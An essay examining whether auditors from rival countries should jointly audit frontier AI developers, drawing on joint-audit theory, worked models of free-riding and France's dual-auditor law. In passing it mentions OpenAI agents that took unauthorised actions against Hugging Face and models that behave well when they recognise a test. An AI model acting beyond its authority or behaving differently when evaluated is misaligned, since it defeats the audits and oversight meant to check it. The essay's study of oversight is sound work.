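# Would pairing auditors from rival countries improve audits of frontier AI companies?

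## Frontier AI audits and the idea of pairing auditors

A frontier AI audit is an outside check of whether a leading AI developer's claims about safety and security are true. The auditor uses non-public information, such as internal test results, security records and conversations with staff, and tells outsiders how far they can rely on what the company says about itself. Only a few companies build frontier systems, most of them in the United States and China.

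Pairing auditors would mean that two organisations from rival countries examine the same company. An American developer would admit both an American auditor (the home auditor) and a Chinese one (the foreign auditor), and a Chinese developer would do the same with the roles reversed. Nobody appears to have tried this at an AI company, so the evidence has to come from the auditing of company accounts, taxation, nuclear inspection, and joint tests of AI models, including those run by allied institutes and those OpenAI and Anthropic have run on each other's models.

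### What an auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors two tasks: to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". A company that truthfully admits to guarding its model files badly would pass the first check but fail any decent security standard. The paper counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

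A frontier AI audit covers the whole company, because a model can do damage without ever reaching a customer. Developers use new models internally to write code and run experiments before releasing them to the public, and an auditor who tests only the released product will miss whatever goes wrong during that use. So the auditor examines the models, how staff use unreleased ones, information security (including whether someone could steal or tamper with a model), and how the company decides to train, release or hold back a system. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

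How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. They regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risk across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. This is a problem for pairing auditors, because a rival government would presumably worry most about such deception, and no auditor can yet rule it out.

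The proposal also focuses on Western companies that do not publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. Several leading Chinese developers do publish theirs. A foreign auditor can download and test these models without permission, but learns very little about the developer's security, decisions or unreleased models by doing so.

A more basic difficulty is that the science may not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. If she is right, two competent and honest auditors could study the same evidence and disagree, which matters a good deal when their governments are rivals.

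### Who does the work, and with what access

At the end of 2026, a handful of organisations do something close to frontier auditing, on terms they negotiate with each company. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, probably has the deepest access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access like an employee's in October. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several others.

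Anthropic calls the arrangement embedded evaluation. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company, observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

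Most access so far has been more limited. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report and an unredacted internal critique of it, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. In the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against the Hugging Face platform. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and saw more than a thousand of the agents' logs.

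Government institutes also test models, but their testing has limits too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute could not properly check the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own claims about them.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. But he also worries that auditors who have a desk in the building and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their friends. The access auditors need can therefore make them less independent, and adding a second auditor might restore some of that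 independence.

The law settles few of these terms. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The act does not require them to hire an auditor. Illinois goes further. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028.

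Companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt if a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The code also specifies evaluators' access in technical detail, including access to a model's internal activations and to versions with the fewest safety restrictions.

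The United States has a voluntary federal accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of these rules requires a second auditor, foreign or domestic.

### Control over what auditors publish

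Auditors must also be able to report the problems they find. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, based on two anonymous sources familiar with the talks.

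The companies said they feared for their trade secrets, because evaluators working inside one laboratory might carry its methods to another. According to Reuters, the parties discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information an evaluator needs to judge risk often overlaps with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property. The companies also choose who reviews them.

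*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises both companies' replies to Reuters. Anthropic said that the description did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve newcomers' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can say so when the cuts are large. One of the anonymous sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

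METR's publications support part of this anonymous account of the negotiation, which would be weak evidence on its own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before the new embedded arrangement and expected different terms in future.

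The terms changed for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. METR freely published its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

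The company did not stop its auditor from disagreeing in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed with the company in thinking it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Readers did lose the means to check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR, and some already don't. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

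Money is also part of the problem. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

Government funding would bring its own pressures. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US government's testing centre, CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Independence means freedom from pressure by anyone, including the auditor's principal, the body to which the auditor answers. If a rival country's auditor also takes part, pressure from the principal might be the larger worry.

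### Three ways to use two auditors

An audit by two auditors can take several forms, which differ in price and likely result. In a joint audit, two independent auditors divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single report for which both are liable. In a double audit, each auditor separately does the entire audit. In a dual audit, they examine different material and give separate opinions. For example, one might assess information security and the other the behaviour of the models.

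Audit quality is the chance that an auditor both finds a serious problem and reports it. It equals *d* × *r*, where *d* is the chance of finding the problem and *r* is the chance of reporting it once found. In a hypothetical case where *d* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.7, a single auditor would find and report the problem 42 percent of the time.

Now add a second auditor who is equally good, makes unrelated mistakes and shares whatever turns up. The chance that at least one of them finds the problem rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. What follows depends on who may publish:

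| Arrangement | Chance of finding | Chance of reporting | Problem comes to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One auditor | 0.60 | 0.70 | 42% |
| Two auditors, either may publish alone | 0.84 | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 | 76% |
| Two auditors, both must sign | 0.84 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 41% |

If both auditors must sign, the extra finding has no effect, because each auditor can block the other. This crude example holds each auditor's effort and courage fixed, while most of the argument about pairing is about whether a second auditor changes them. But it shows why the claim that "two auditors are better than one" can't be tested without specifying whether both must sign.

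### Mild rivals and security rivals

The United States, Britain and the European Union compete fairly mildly over AI. Each wants companies to build there and wants a say in the rules, but they are largely allies with long experience of sharing sensitive information. Still, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that the US government alone would end up reviewing frontier AI. Pairing a British auditor with an American one would address those fears with little risk to American security.

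The rivalry between the United States and China is about security. Each government has to assume that the other would use anything it learned inside a laboratory for military or commercial advantage, and Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China for that reason. The two governments have held talks about AI risk, beginning with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, but talks do not require anyone to open a laboratory to foreign auditors. Evidence from pairs of auditors from friendly countries, or from two accounting firms in one city, may therefore be of little use in predicting how an audit would go with a Chinese auditor in San Francisco.

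### The case for pairing, and the worries that go with it

Supporters of pairing can make three claims, each open to test.

**Two auditors find more.** Different teams have different skills and blind spots. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, and two organisations can fill more of those roles than one. Pairing may also have a benefit specific to AI. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but two auditors with different identities could at least compare results.

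One objection to pairing auditors is that each may do less work if the other's work also protects them. Accounting theorists have modelled how this can lead two auditors to find less than one would. The other objection is that a double audit means paying for everything twice, and the shortage of people qualified to do the work may be a bigger problem than the money.

**Each auditor checks the other.** A company that wants a finding softened has to pressure two organisations instead of one, and an auditor tempted to go along works with a colleague who has seen the same evidence and could object. Rivalry should strengthen this check, because an American auditor and a Chinese one are unlikely to both become friends of the company in the way Chiodo fears, and neither has much reason to cover for the other. But rivalry can also produce deadlock. A foreign auditor might refuse to sign to delay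 a competitor's product, or a home auditor might dismiss a sound finding as sabotage. If the evidence is as open to interpretation as Cotra thinks, outsiders would struggle to tell obstruction from honest disagreement.

**Each government believes its own auditor.** This argument for pairing is about trust more than detection, so it would have some appeal even if the second auditor found nothing new. METR asks its readers to accept conclusions whose best evidence they cannot see. An American official might accept them, but a Chinese official has much less reason to and would presumably give more weight to a Chinese expert who had seen the evidence in person.

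That expert would then know it and might leak it. Reuters found that American companies worried that evaluators might pass information to other American companies, and a foreign auditor could pass it to a foreign state. Each additional auditor also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses.

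## Why a second auditor can reduce effort

Free-riding is the main theoretical objection to putting two auditors on one company. An auditor works hard partly because missing a problem would cost it money and damage its reputation. When there are two auditors, each has a reason to do less, because the other may catch the problem and will pay part of the damages if neither does.

### Big firms and small firms

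Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) published the first theoretical model of joint audits in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* In the model, each firm decides how much evidence to gather, knowing that another firm is gathering some too. The researchers were answering a popular argument that two pieces of evidence about, say, an asset's value can't be worse than one, because the auditors can ignore the second if it is useless. That is true of evidence the auditors already have, but it leaves out the decision about how much to gather.

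In the model, each audit firm chooses the precision of its evidence, meaning how closely the evidence pins down the true figure. Greater precision costs more money. If a wrong figure slips through, lawsuits and lost reputation also cost money, and joint auditors share those costs. Deng and colleagues assume that a big firm pays less than a small one for each additional bit of precision and bears more of the cost of a misstatement.

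They compare one big firm alone, two big firms together, and a big firm with a small one. Two big firms produce evidence exactly as precise as one big firm's, for lower fees. A big firm and a small one produce less precise evidence than the big firm would alone. This pair also charges less than the big firm alone if the small firm's technology is nearly as good and the big firm bears a large share of the misstatement costs, so a company could pay less and get a worse audit.

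Regulators wanted the mismatched pair. To help smaller firms grow, the European Commission considered in 2010 requiring large companies to hire at least one auditor from outside the Big Four, the accounting networks that dominate the market. Deng and colleagues warned that such a rule could damage audit quality.

Their result on fees is less certain. If two big firms provided the same evidence as one for less money, companies would presumably hire them in pairs without being required to by law, and few do. Deng and colleagues assume that working together has no fixed cost, and acknowledge that such a cost could eliminate the saving. Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland (2021), in *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, a report for the Dutch finance ministry, add that each firm may charge a premium to cover the risk of the other's mistakes, since both are responsible for the report they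 sign.

### A worked example

A much simpler example produces the same pattern. Suppose each unit of effort prevents a loss *L*, of which the auditor would have borne a share *s*. Effort *e* costs the auditor *c·e²/2*, so each unit costs more than the last, as it would if auditors did the easy checks first. The auditor stops when the next unit would cost as much as it saves the auditor, at *c·e = sL*, or *e = sL/c*. Let *L* be 100, and let *c* be 10 for a strong auditor and 20 for a weak one.

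| Arrangement | Effort | Total effort | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One strong auditor bears the whole loss | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| Two strong auditors each bear half | 5 + 5 | 10 | 250 |
| A strong auditor bears 70%, a weak one 30% | 7 + 1.5 | 8.5 | 267.5 |
| Two strong auditors each bear the whole loss for their own report | 10 + 10 | 20 | 1,000 |

Two equal auditors who split the loss also split the work, so together they do no more checking than one auditor would. The total cost halves because neither reaches the expensive checks.

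The mismatched pair does less because, when the shares of the loss add up to one, total effort is a weighted average of what each auditor would do alone. The strong auditor alone would do 10 and the weak one 5, so the pair does 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. An average can't exceed its largest member, so no way of dividing a single loss will get more effort from the pair than from the strong auditor alone. Getting more requires increasing the total amount that the auditors stand to lose, as in the last row of the table.

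That last row resembles a double audit. It costs twice as much as a single audit and provides twice the effort. Getting an effort of 20 from one auditor would cost more, at 2,000. The two auditors may not find twice as much, though, because the second may repeat the first one's checks.

Every row also assumes that courts and customers can make the auditors pay. An American court might struggle to collect from a Chinese auditor who has gone home. If the two auditors are each liable for half the loss but nobody can collect the foreign half, the foreign auditor has no financial reason to make any effort, and the home auditor's effort is 5. The pair would then supply half the effort of one auditor working alone. Letting claimants recover the whole sum from the home auditor would bring its effort back to 10.

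But auditors can lose more than money. A foreign auditor that answers to a government that fears the company's models has its own loss to prevent, in addition to any the home auditor bears. This would move the pair towards the last row of the table, and is probably the best theoretical reason to expect rival governments' auditors to work harder than two accounting firms.

The illustration leaves out professional standards, pride in the work and any review of one auditor's files by the other. It also leaves out the cost of getting started, which a second auditor would incur again. In the equal pair, the saving of 250 disappears once the second auditor's preparation and the coordination between the two cost more than that. At an AI company, those costs would include secure access for another team and the time staff spend answering the same questions twice.

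### How auditors react to each other

The most serious omission in the example is that neither auditor responds to what the other does. An auditor looking for a hidden flaw surely would, because searching further is worth less if a colleague has probably found the flaw already.

Suppose instead that each auditor chooses its chance *p* of finding a flaw, at a cost proportional to *p²*, and that the loss occurs only if both miss it. Suppose also that one auditor bearing the whole loss would choose 0.6. An auditor who bears half the loss, and whose colleague finds the flaw with probability *q*, then chooses *p* = 0.3 × (1 − *q*). Two such auditors settle at about 0.23 each. Together they find the flaw 41 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for one auditor alone.

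Larger penalties do little to fix this. In this example, doubling liability means each auditor pays the whole loss, but only when both miss the flaw. Each then chooses an effort of 0.375, and together they find the flaw 61 percent of the time. Separate reports help far more here. If each auditor signs its own report and pays whenever that report misses the flaw, regardless of what the other found, each returns to an effort of 0.6. The pair then finds the flaw 84 percent of the time if their misses are unrelated.

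Two equal auditors do worse than one here, whereas Deng and colleagues find that two big firms do as well as one. The results differ because Deng and colleagues look at the total precision of the two firms' evidence, while here finding the same flaw a second time adds nothing. Looking for a dangerous behaviour in an AI model seems closer to searching for flaws than to pooling evidence, so Deng and colleagues' result may be too optimistic for AI.

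Rivalry changes the calculation because *q* is the chance that the colleague will report the flaw as well as find it. A Chinese auditor who suspects an American colleague of protecting an American company will rely on that colleague less and do more. If neither auditor expected any help from the other, each would choose 0.3 and the pair would reach 51 percent, provided that they did share what they found. That is better than 41 percent but still worse than one auditor, because each bears only half the loss. Distrust therefore solves only part of the problem, and the rest depends on what each side has at stake. In the case that Dyck, Kourouxous and Lorenz (2025) model, two tax authorities audit one firm together, and each has revenue of its own to lose.

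Defenders of joint audits could reply that real auditors don't behave like this. A joint auditor knows that another firm will go through its work and may criticize it, which should make it more careful. Hoos and colleagues tested this idea in *Who's Watching?*, an experiment with 47 senior auditors and partners from a Big Four firm. The participants judged whether a company was likely to stay in business under one of three arrangements: a joint audit, a review inside their own firm, or no review.

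The auditors in all three groups followed much the same process in making their judgement. But those in the joint audit were the least sceptical about the company's survival, and those facing an internal review were significantly more sceptical than both other groups. One explanation the researchers offer, according to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, is that two firms share the accountability and the consequences of a bad outcome. The sample was small, with 47 auditors from one firm split across the three groups. Still, the result goes against the idea that an outside colleague's scrutiny is enough to offset free-riding.

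### Gains from working together

Two auditors may also make each other more productive. One might explain a system that the other would have taken a week to understand, or recognise that an oddity in the other's results is serious. If these gains are large enough, a pair can do better than a single auditor even though each member puts in less effort.

Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani (2021) built a model with both free-riding and this kind of synergy. They find that joint audits give higher quality at lower cost than single audits when synergy is high enough. When it is low, the auditors have trouble coordinating, and joint audits can be lower in quality and more expensive. Mazars (2022), an accounting firm that campaigns for joint audits, reproduces their abstract in a submission to the European Commission.

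In the table above, the mismatched pair supplied 8.5 units of effort, while one strong auditor supplied 10. If their efforts stayed the same, working together would have to make each unit about 18 percent more productive for the pair to match the strong auditor.

Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani write that synergy might be low because rival accounting firms may not want to teach each other their methods. Auditors from the United States and China would have that reason and a stronger one, since each government might forbid its auditor to explain certain findings. An American auditor who found a weakness in a developer's security could hardly describe it in detail to a Chinese colleague. So distrust stops rival auditors both from relying on each other's work and from helping each other, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

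The auditors' relative skill also matters. In the model by Biehl and her co-authors, quality is high and costs are low when both auditors are similarly expert, and free-riding is most likely when they are not. Giving more of the work to the better auditor can help an unequal pair but harm an equal one. In France, Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß (2018) find that a more balanced split went with lower quality and higher fees, which is evidence against sharing the work evenly.

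A government that insists on a foreign auditor for AI audits should therefore care how good that auditor is. Pairing an experienced evaluator with a newly created foreign institute would be much like pairing the big and small firms in Deng and colleagues' paper. Splitting the work equally to respect national pride could then make the audit worse.

Bleibtreu and Stefani (2021), in *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*, note that regulators use joint audits to try to increase both effort and independence. Free-riding could reduce effort, but a second auditor might still be worth having for independence if the company can't play the two auditors off against each other.

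### Shopping for the friendlier auditor

Opinion shopping is a company's search for an auditor who will approve what it wants to report. Usually the company switches firms, but it can also seek a more agreeable auditor within the same firm. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* gives the example of Carl Bass, who worked on professional standards at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Bass questioned some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off the account under pressure from Enron's management.

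Companies that shop for favourable audit opinions seem to get them. Choi, Chung and their co-authors studied a large number of financially distressed American companies, most of which shopped for opinions, according to the American Accounting Association. Those that did were less likely to receive a warning that they might go out of business, and misstatements in their accounts increased. The association also describes research which found that competition for clients encouraged companies to shop for favourable opinions on their internal controls, the systems meant to keep accounts reliable.

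In a joint audit, the company can shop for a favourable opinion without dismissing either auditor. It can take a disputed question to whichever auditor is more likely to agree, and each has an incentive to please the client because the two compete. This argument comes from a 2012 version of Deng and colleagues' model, as summarised in *Joint Audit*, a research review by Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013). The abstract of the 2014 paper mentions only free-riding, so the shopping argument probably deserves less weight than the main result.

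Both auditors have to sign, so a company that wins over the lenient one still needs the strict one's signature. It would have to use the lenient auditor to put pressure on the strict one, for example by pointing out that an equally qualified colleague sees no problem, or by hinting at who will get next year's contract. If the strict auditor gives in, the joint audit is worse than useless, because readers will think that two firms reached the same view independently. If either auditor may publish alone, the tactic mostly fails, since the lenient auditor can't silence the strict one.

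AI companies currently choose their own evaluators, which gives them leverage to shop for a favorable opinion. They would have much less leverage if each government appointed an auditor, because they would have no contract to offer or withdraw. The foreign auditor might instead try to please its own government, which may prefer alarming findings about a competitor to reassuring ones.

A company can also shop for a favorable auditor without finding a dishonest one. An auditor who approves something improper is plainly at fault when standards are settled, but if the science of AI risk is as unsettled as Cotra argues, a company can probably find a competent evaluator who sincerely shares its view of a disputed result.

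### Shared blind spots

A second auditor will add little if they overlook the same things as the first, even if both are honest and work hard. When each auditor has a 0.6 probability of finding a flaw, the probability that at least one finds it is 0.84 only if their misses are independent.

Now suppose that the auditors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means their misses are unrelated and 1 means they always miss the same flaws. The chance that both miss a flaw rises from 0.16 to 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.28, so the pair finds it with probability 0.72. The second auditor now adds 12 percentage points instead of 24. When the first auditor misses a flaw, the second catches it 30 percent of the time instead of 60.

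An unfamiliar perspective can therefore make up for a large gap in skill. A second auditor who finds only 30 percent of flaws, but whose misses are unrelated to the first auditor's, also raises the pair's chance of finding a flaw to 0.72 (1 − 0.4 × 0.7). That auditor adds as much as one who finds twice as many flaws but shares half the first auditor's blind spots. This is the best reply to the objection that a foreign auditor may be less experienced, although a weaker auditor still brings all the effort problems that Deng and colleagues describe.

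Some accounting research supports the idea that differences between auditors help. In *Diversity of Signing Auditors*, the American Accounting Association summarises a study in which teams whose members think differently did better work, especially on difficult audits. Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam suggest that joint audits could reduce cognitive bias, such as a team's tendency to look for evidence that supports what it already believes. In a passage quoted by Mazars, they add the condition that each team should review the other's assumptions independently, perhaps even forensically. Two auditors who only divide up the work would not get this benefit.

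Differences may also make free-riding harder. Deng, Kim, Lu and Ye have modelled two junior auditors who work under a partner, who makes the final decision. University of Toronto Mississauga's *The impact of diversity on audit efficiency* explains that similar colleagues can quietly take turns working, one this year and the other the next. When colleagues have different skills, each one's work makes the other's more productive, so both have more reason to keep working. Mixed teams do better if, for example, the partner is cautious and the staff expect to stay at the firm for a long time, but similar teams can be more efficient in other conditions.

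A French study by Marmousez, which Mazars also cites, gives a related explanation for a disappointing result: two Big Four firms with the same procedures and the same reputation at risk are likely to rely on each other. This need not contradict what Biehl and her co-authors found about similar auditors, because they compared levels of expertise and Marmousez was thinking of methods. An ideal pair would have about the same expertise but use different methods.

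An American auditor and a Chinese one might fit that description. They may have studied different accidents and worry about different kinds of misuse, and the Chinese auditor will probably notice failures that appear in Chinese and that the American would miss. But AI researchers in both countries read many of the same papers, and nobody seems to have measured how often they miss the same problems. Two Americans, one trained in computer security and the other in biology, could easily have less in common professionally than two machine-learning researchers from Beijing and San Francisco.

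The auditors can also share mistakes for reasons unrelated to their training. If both rely on documents the company selected, a well-chosen omission will mislead them both, however different their backgrounds. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a familiar test will also mislead them both. If both auditors run the same tests in the same way, the correlation approaches 1 and the chance of finding the flaw falls back towards 0.6.

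Running the same tests has one use, which is to let each auditor check the other's results. If the American auditor reports that a model refused every request for help with a weapon, the Chinese auditor can repeat the test. Repeating the test would catch a careless or falsified result, but not a danger the test can't detect. A pair could agree on a small common set of tests and choose the rest separately, without telling each other their choices until both had finished. Neither could then skip a check on the assumption that the other was doing it.

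## France since 1966: two auditors required by law

France is the largest economy where every listed company that publishes consolidated accounts (combined accounts for a parent company and its subsidiaries) must hire two auditors. Parliament introduced the requirement in 1966. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that legislators wanted more transparent accounts, less fraud, and less risk of collusion between management and a single auditor. Later laws extended the requirement to unlisted groups, banks and political parties, according to *Joint Audit in France* (2022), a guide by the French audit regulator, H3C.

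### How a French joint audit runs

Companies appoint each auditor for a renewable six-year term. During that term, a company can't dismiss an auditor for objecting to its decisions, which should make opinion shopping harder. The auditor also has longer to recover the cost of learning the business. Some companies replace both auditors at once, while others stagger the appointments so that the remaining auditor can brief the new one.

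Auditors' long terms don't protect them completely. For *Etude exploratoire de la structuration du Co-commissariat aux comptes en France*, David and Mhirsi (2011) interviewed 18 partners at French audit firms. One said that a larger joint auditor had lobbied the client's management until the smaller firm resigned.

At the start of an audit, each firm separately studies the company, assesses where its accounts are most likely to be wrong, and decides how large an error must be to matter. The two firms then agree on a plan and divide the detailed checks, so most of the work is done only once. From time to time they change who checks what, so that each firm gets to know the whole company.

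Each firm also reviews the other's procedures, evidence and conclusions, and must record in its own files why it finds the other's evidence sufficient. According to H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, the regulator's inspectors have made checking this cross-review a priority for about 15 years and have found faults with how auditors do it. Auditors from rival countries might find this step the hardest to copy, because each would have to open its files to the other.

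Both firms sign one report. If they disagree, the report must set out both opinions, so neither firm can keep the other's objection from readers, as it could if the two had to agree before either could report anything.

The two firms share liability for an opinion they both signed. Anyone who loses money because of a fault in it can claim the full sum from either firm, which can then recover the other's share. Because the firms still split the loss, the incentive to free-ride remains. Disciplinary penalties may weaken that incentive a little. The regulator judges each auditor's conduct separately and can punish both for the same fault, so the pair has more to lose than a single auditor would.

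### Two auditors from one firm

For decades, many large French companies nominally had two auditors, but both came from the same firm. The law did not specify how the two should relate to each other, and it let partners in audit firms take appointments in their own names. *Commissaires aux comptes*, Hyest's written question to the justice minister in June 1993, described companies that had appointed an audit firm together with one of its own partners, or two partners from the same firm.

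The heads of the stock-market regulator and the national auditors' body initiated a study of auditors' ethics, which a working group under Yves Le Portz carried out between March and July 1992. The group's report, which Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues date to 1993, found that both auditors belonged to the same network at about 20 percent of the 100 largest French firms. It recommended ending the practice. Some large French and international audit firms objected, and the press reported in May 1993 that they were preparing to get around the proposed rules.

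The minister replied to Hyest that July. He said the auditors had to be independent of each other as well as of the company, so they could not come from the same firm. He thought this probably ruled out two auditors from the same network too, but he left the final decision to the courts.

According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, the profession banned the practice in its revised code of conduct the same year. An official report from about 1999, available from Vie publique, describes slower progress, with the first concrete measures, including a new code in 1998, coming from a second Le Portz group set up in 1996. That report is mostly about audit firms that also sell legal advice and consulting, so it may describe different rules.

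The ban led companies to hire different auditors, and smaller audit firms gained appointments. Charles Piot, a French accounting researcher whose work Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues summarise, found that companies changing auditors between 1996 and 1998 did so mainly to end "fictitious" joint audits. They may have waited until then for their auditors' six-year terms to run out.

So it took 27 years from the original law to establish that the two auditors had to come from separate firms. An AI company could hardly present an American and a Chinese institute as independent if they were branches of one organisation. But the two institutes might hire the same contractor to run their tests, or depend on the same donor, and a rule based only on nationality would miss this.

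### Cases in which the second auditor objected

Supporters of joint audits often cite Vivendi Universal, a French media group. In the early 2000s, its auditor Arthur Andersen stayed silent about Vivendi's accounting for its acquisition of the broadcaster BSkyB. The other auditor, a smaller firm, Salustro Reydel, disclosed the irregularity with support from the financial market authorities. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues take the case as a sign that joint liability gives auditors a strong incentive to speak up.

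H3C adds the case of Marionnaud, and argues that no major listed French company has gone bankrupt because of fraud. Critics reply that France has had financial scandals involving auditors, such as Crédit Lyonnais and Pallas-Stern. Big frauds are too rare for a count of them to settle much, and a count would also leave out the problems that auditors stop early. One partner told David and Mhirsi about a proposed accounting treatment that one joint auditor was willing to accept and the other fought. The company dropped it, and outsiders presumably never heard about it.

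These cases show that a second auditor sometimes catches what the first lets through, but not how often this happens, or how often two auditors miss something that one careful auditor would have found.

### Comparing France with other countries

Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so most of them use abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that normal business does not explain. Managers can inflate profit by, for example, booking sales too early, and a good auditor should limit this. One common method assumes that working capital (roughly, stock and unpaid customer bills minus unpaid supplier bills) grows in line with sales:

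abnormal accruals = this year's working capital − (last year's working capital ÷ last year's sales) × this year's sales

Suppose a company had working capital of €20 million last year on sales of €100 million. If sales rise to €110 million, its working capital should be €22 million. If it reports €27 million, the other €5 million is abnormal. Researchers divide the €5 million by the company's total assets so that they can compare companies of different sizes. If total assets are €200 million, the result is 0.025.

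Lesage and Ratzinger-Sakel matched French companies with similar German ones. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues report that the French companies showed no sign of better audits but paid their auditors higher audit fees and higher total fees.

André and co-authors compared listed companies in France, Italy and the UK from 2007 to 2011. They too found significantly higher audit fees in France, but no significant difference in the size of abnormal accruals. They attributed the higher fees to the cost of coordinating two auditors. The comparison includes both large and small companies, probably in different proportions in each country, which weakens it.

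*Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality* (Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by studying only members of the S&P Europe 350, an index of very large companies, from 2009 to 2016. Excluding financial companies and those with missing data left 2,013 yearly observations from 16 countries, 282 of them from France. Abnormal accruals averaged 0.020 in France and 0.026 elsewhere. Once the researchers adjusted for size, profitability, debt and other differences, the French figure was 0.0047 lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

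That is weaker evidence against joint audits than it sounds, because the margin of error is wide enough that French abnormal accruals could be anywhere from about 40 percent lower than the average elsewhere to 5 percent higher. When the researchers left out British and Irish companies, whose auditors face a different risk of lawsuits, the French figure was lower by 0.0076, a statistically significant difference. When they compared France only with countries whose legal systems have French roots, such as Belgium and Spain, the difference shrank to 0.0038 and was no longer significant.

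France did worse on their other test. They counted how often a company's profit rose by 2 percent or less, because managers facing a small fall in profit may be tempted to report a small rise instead. The odds of such a rise were about 2.4 times as high for French companies. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues say that no earlier study had linked joint audits to lower quality.

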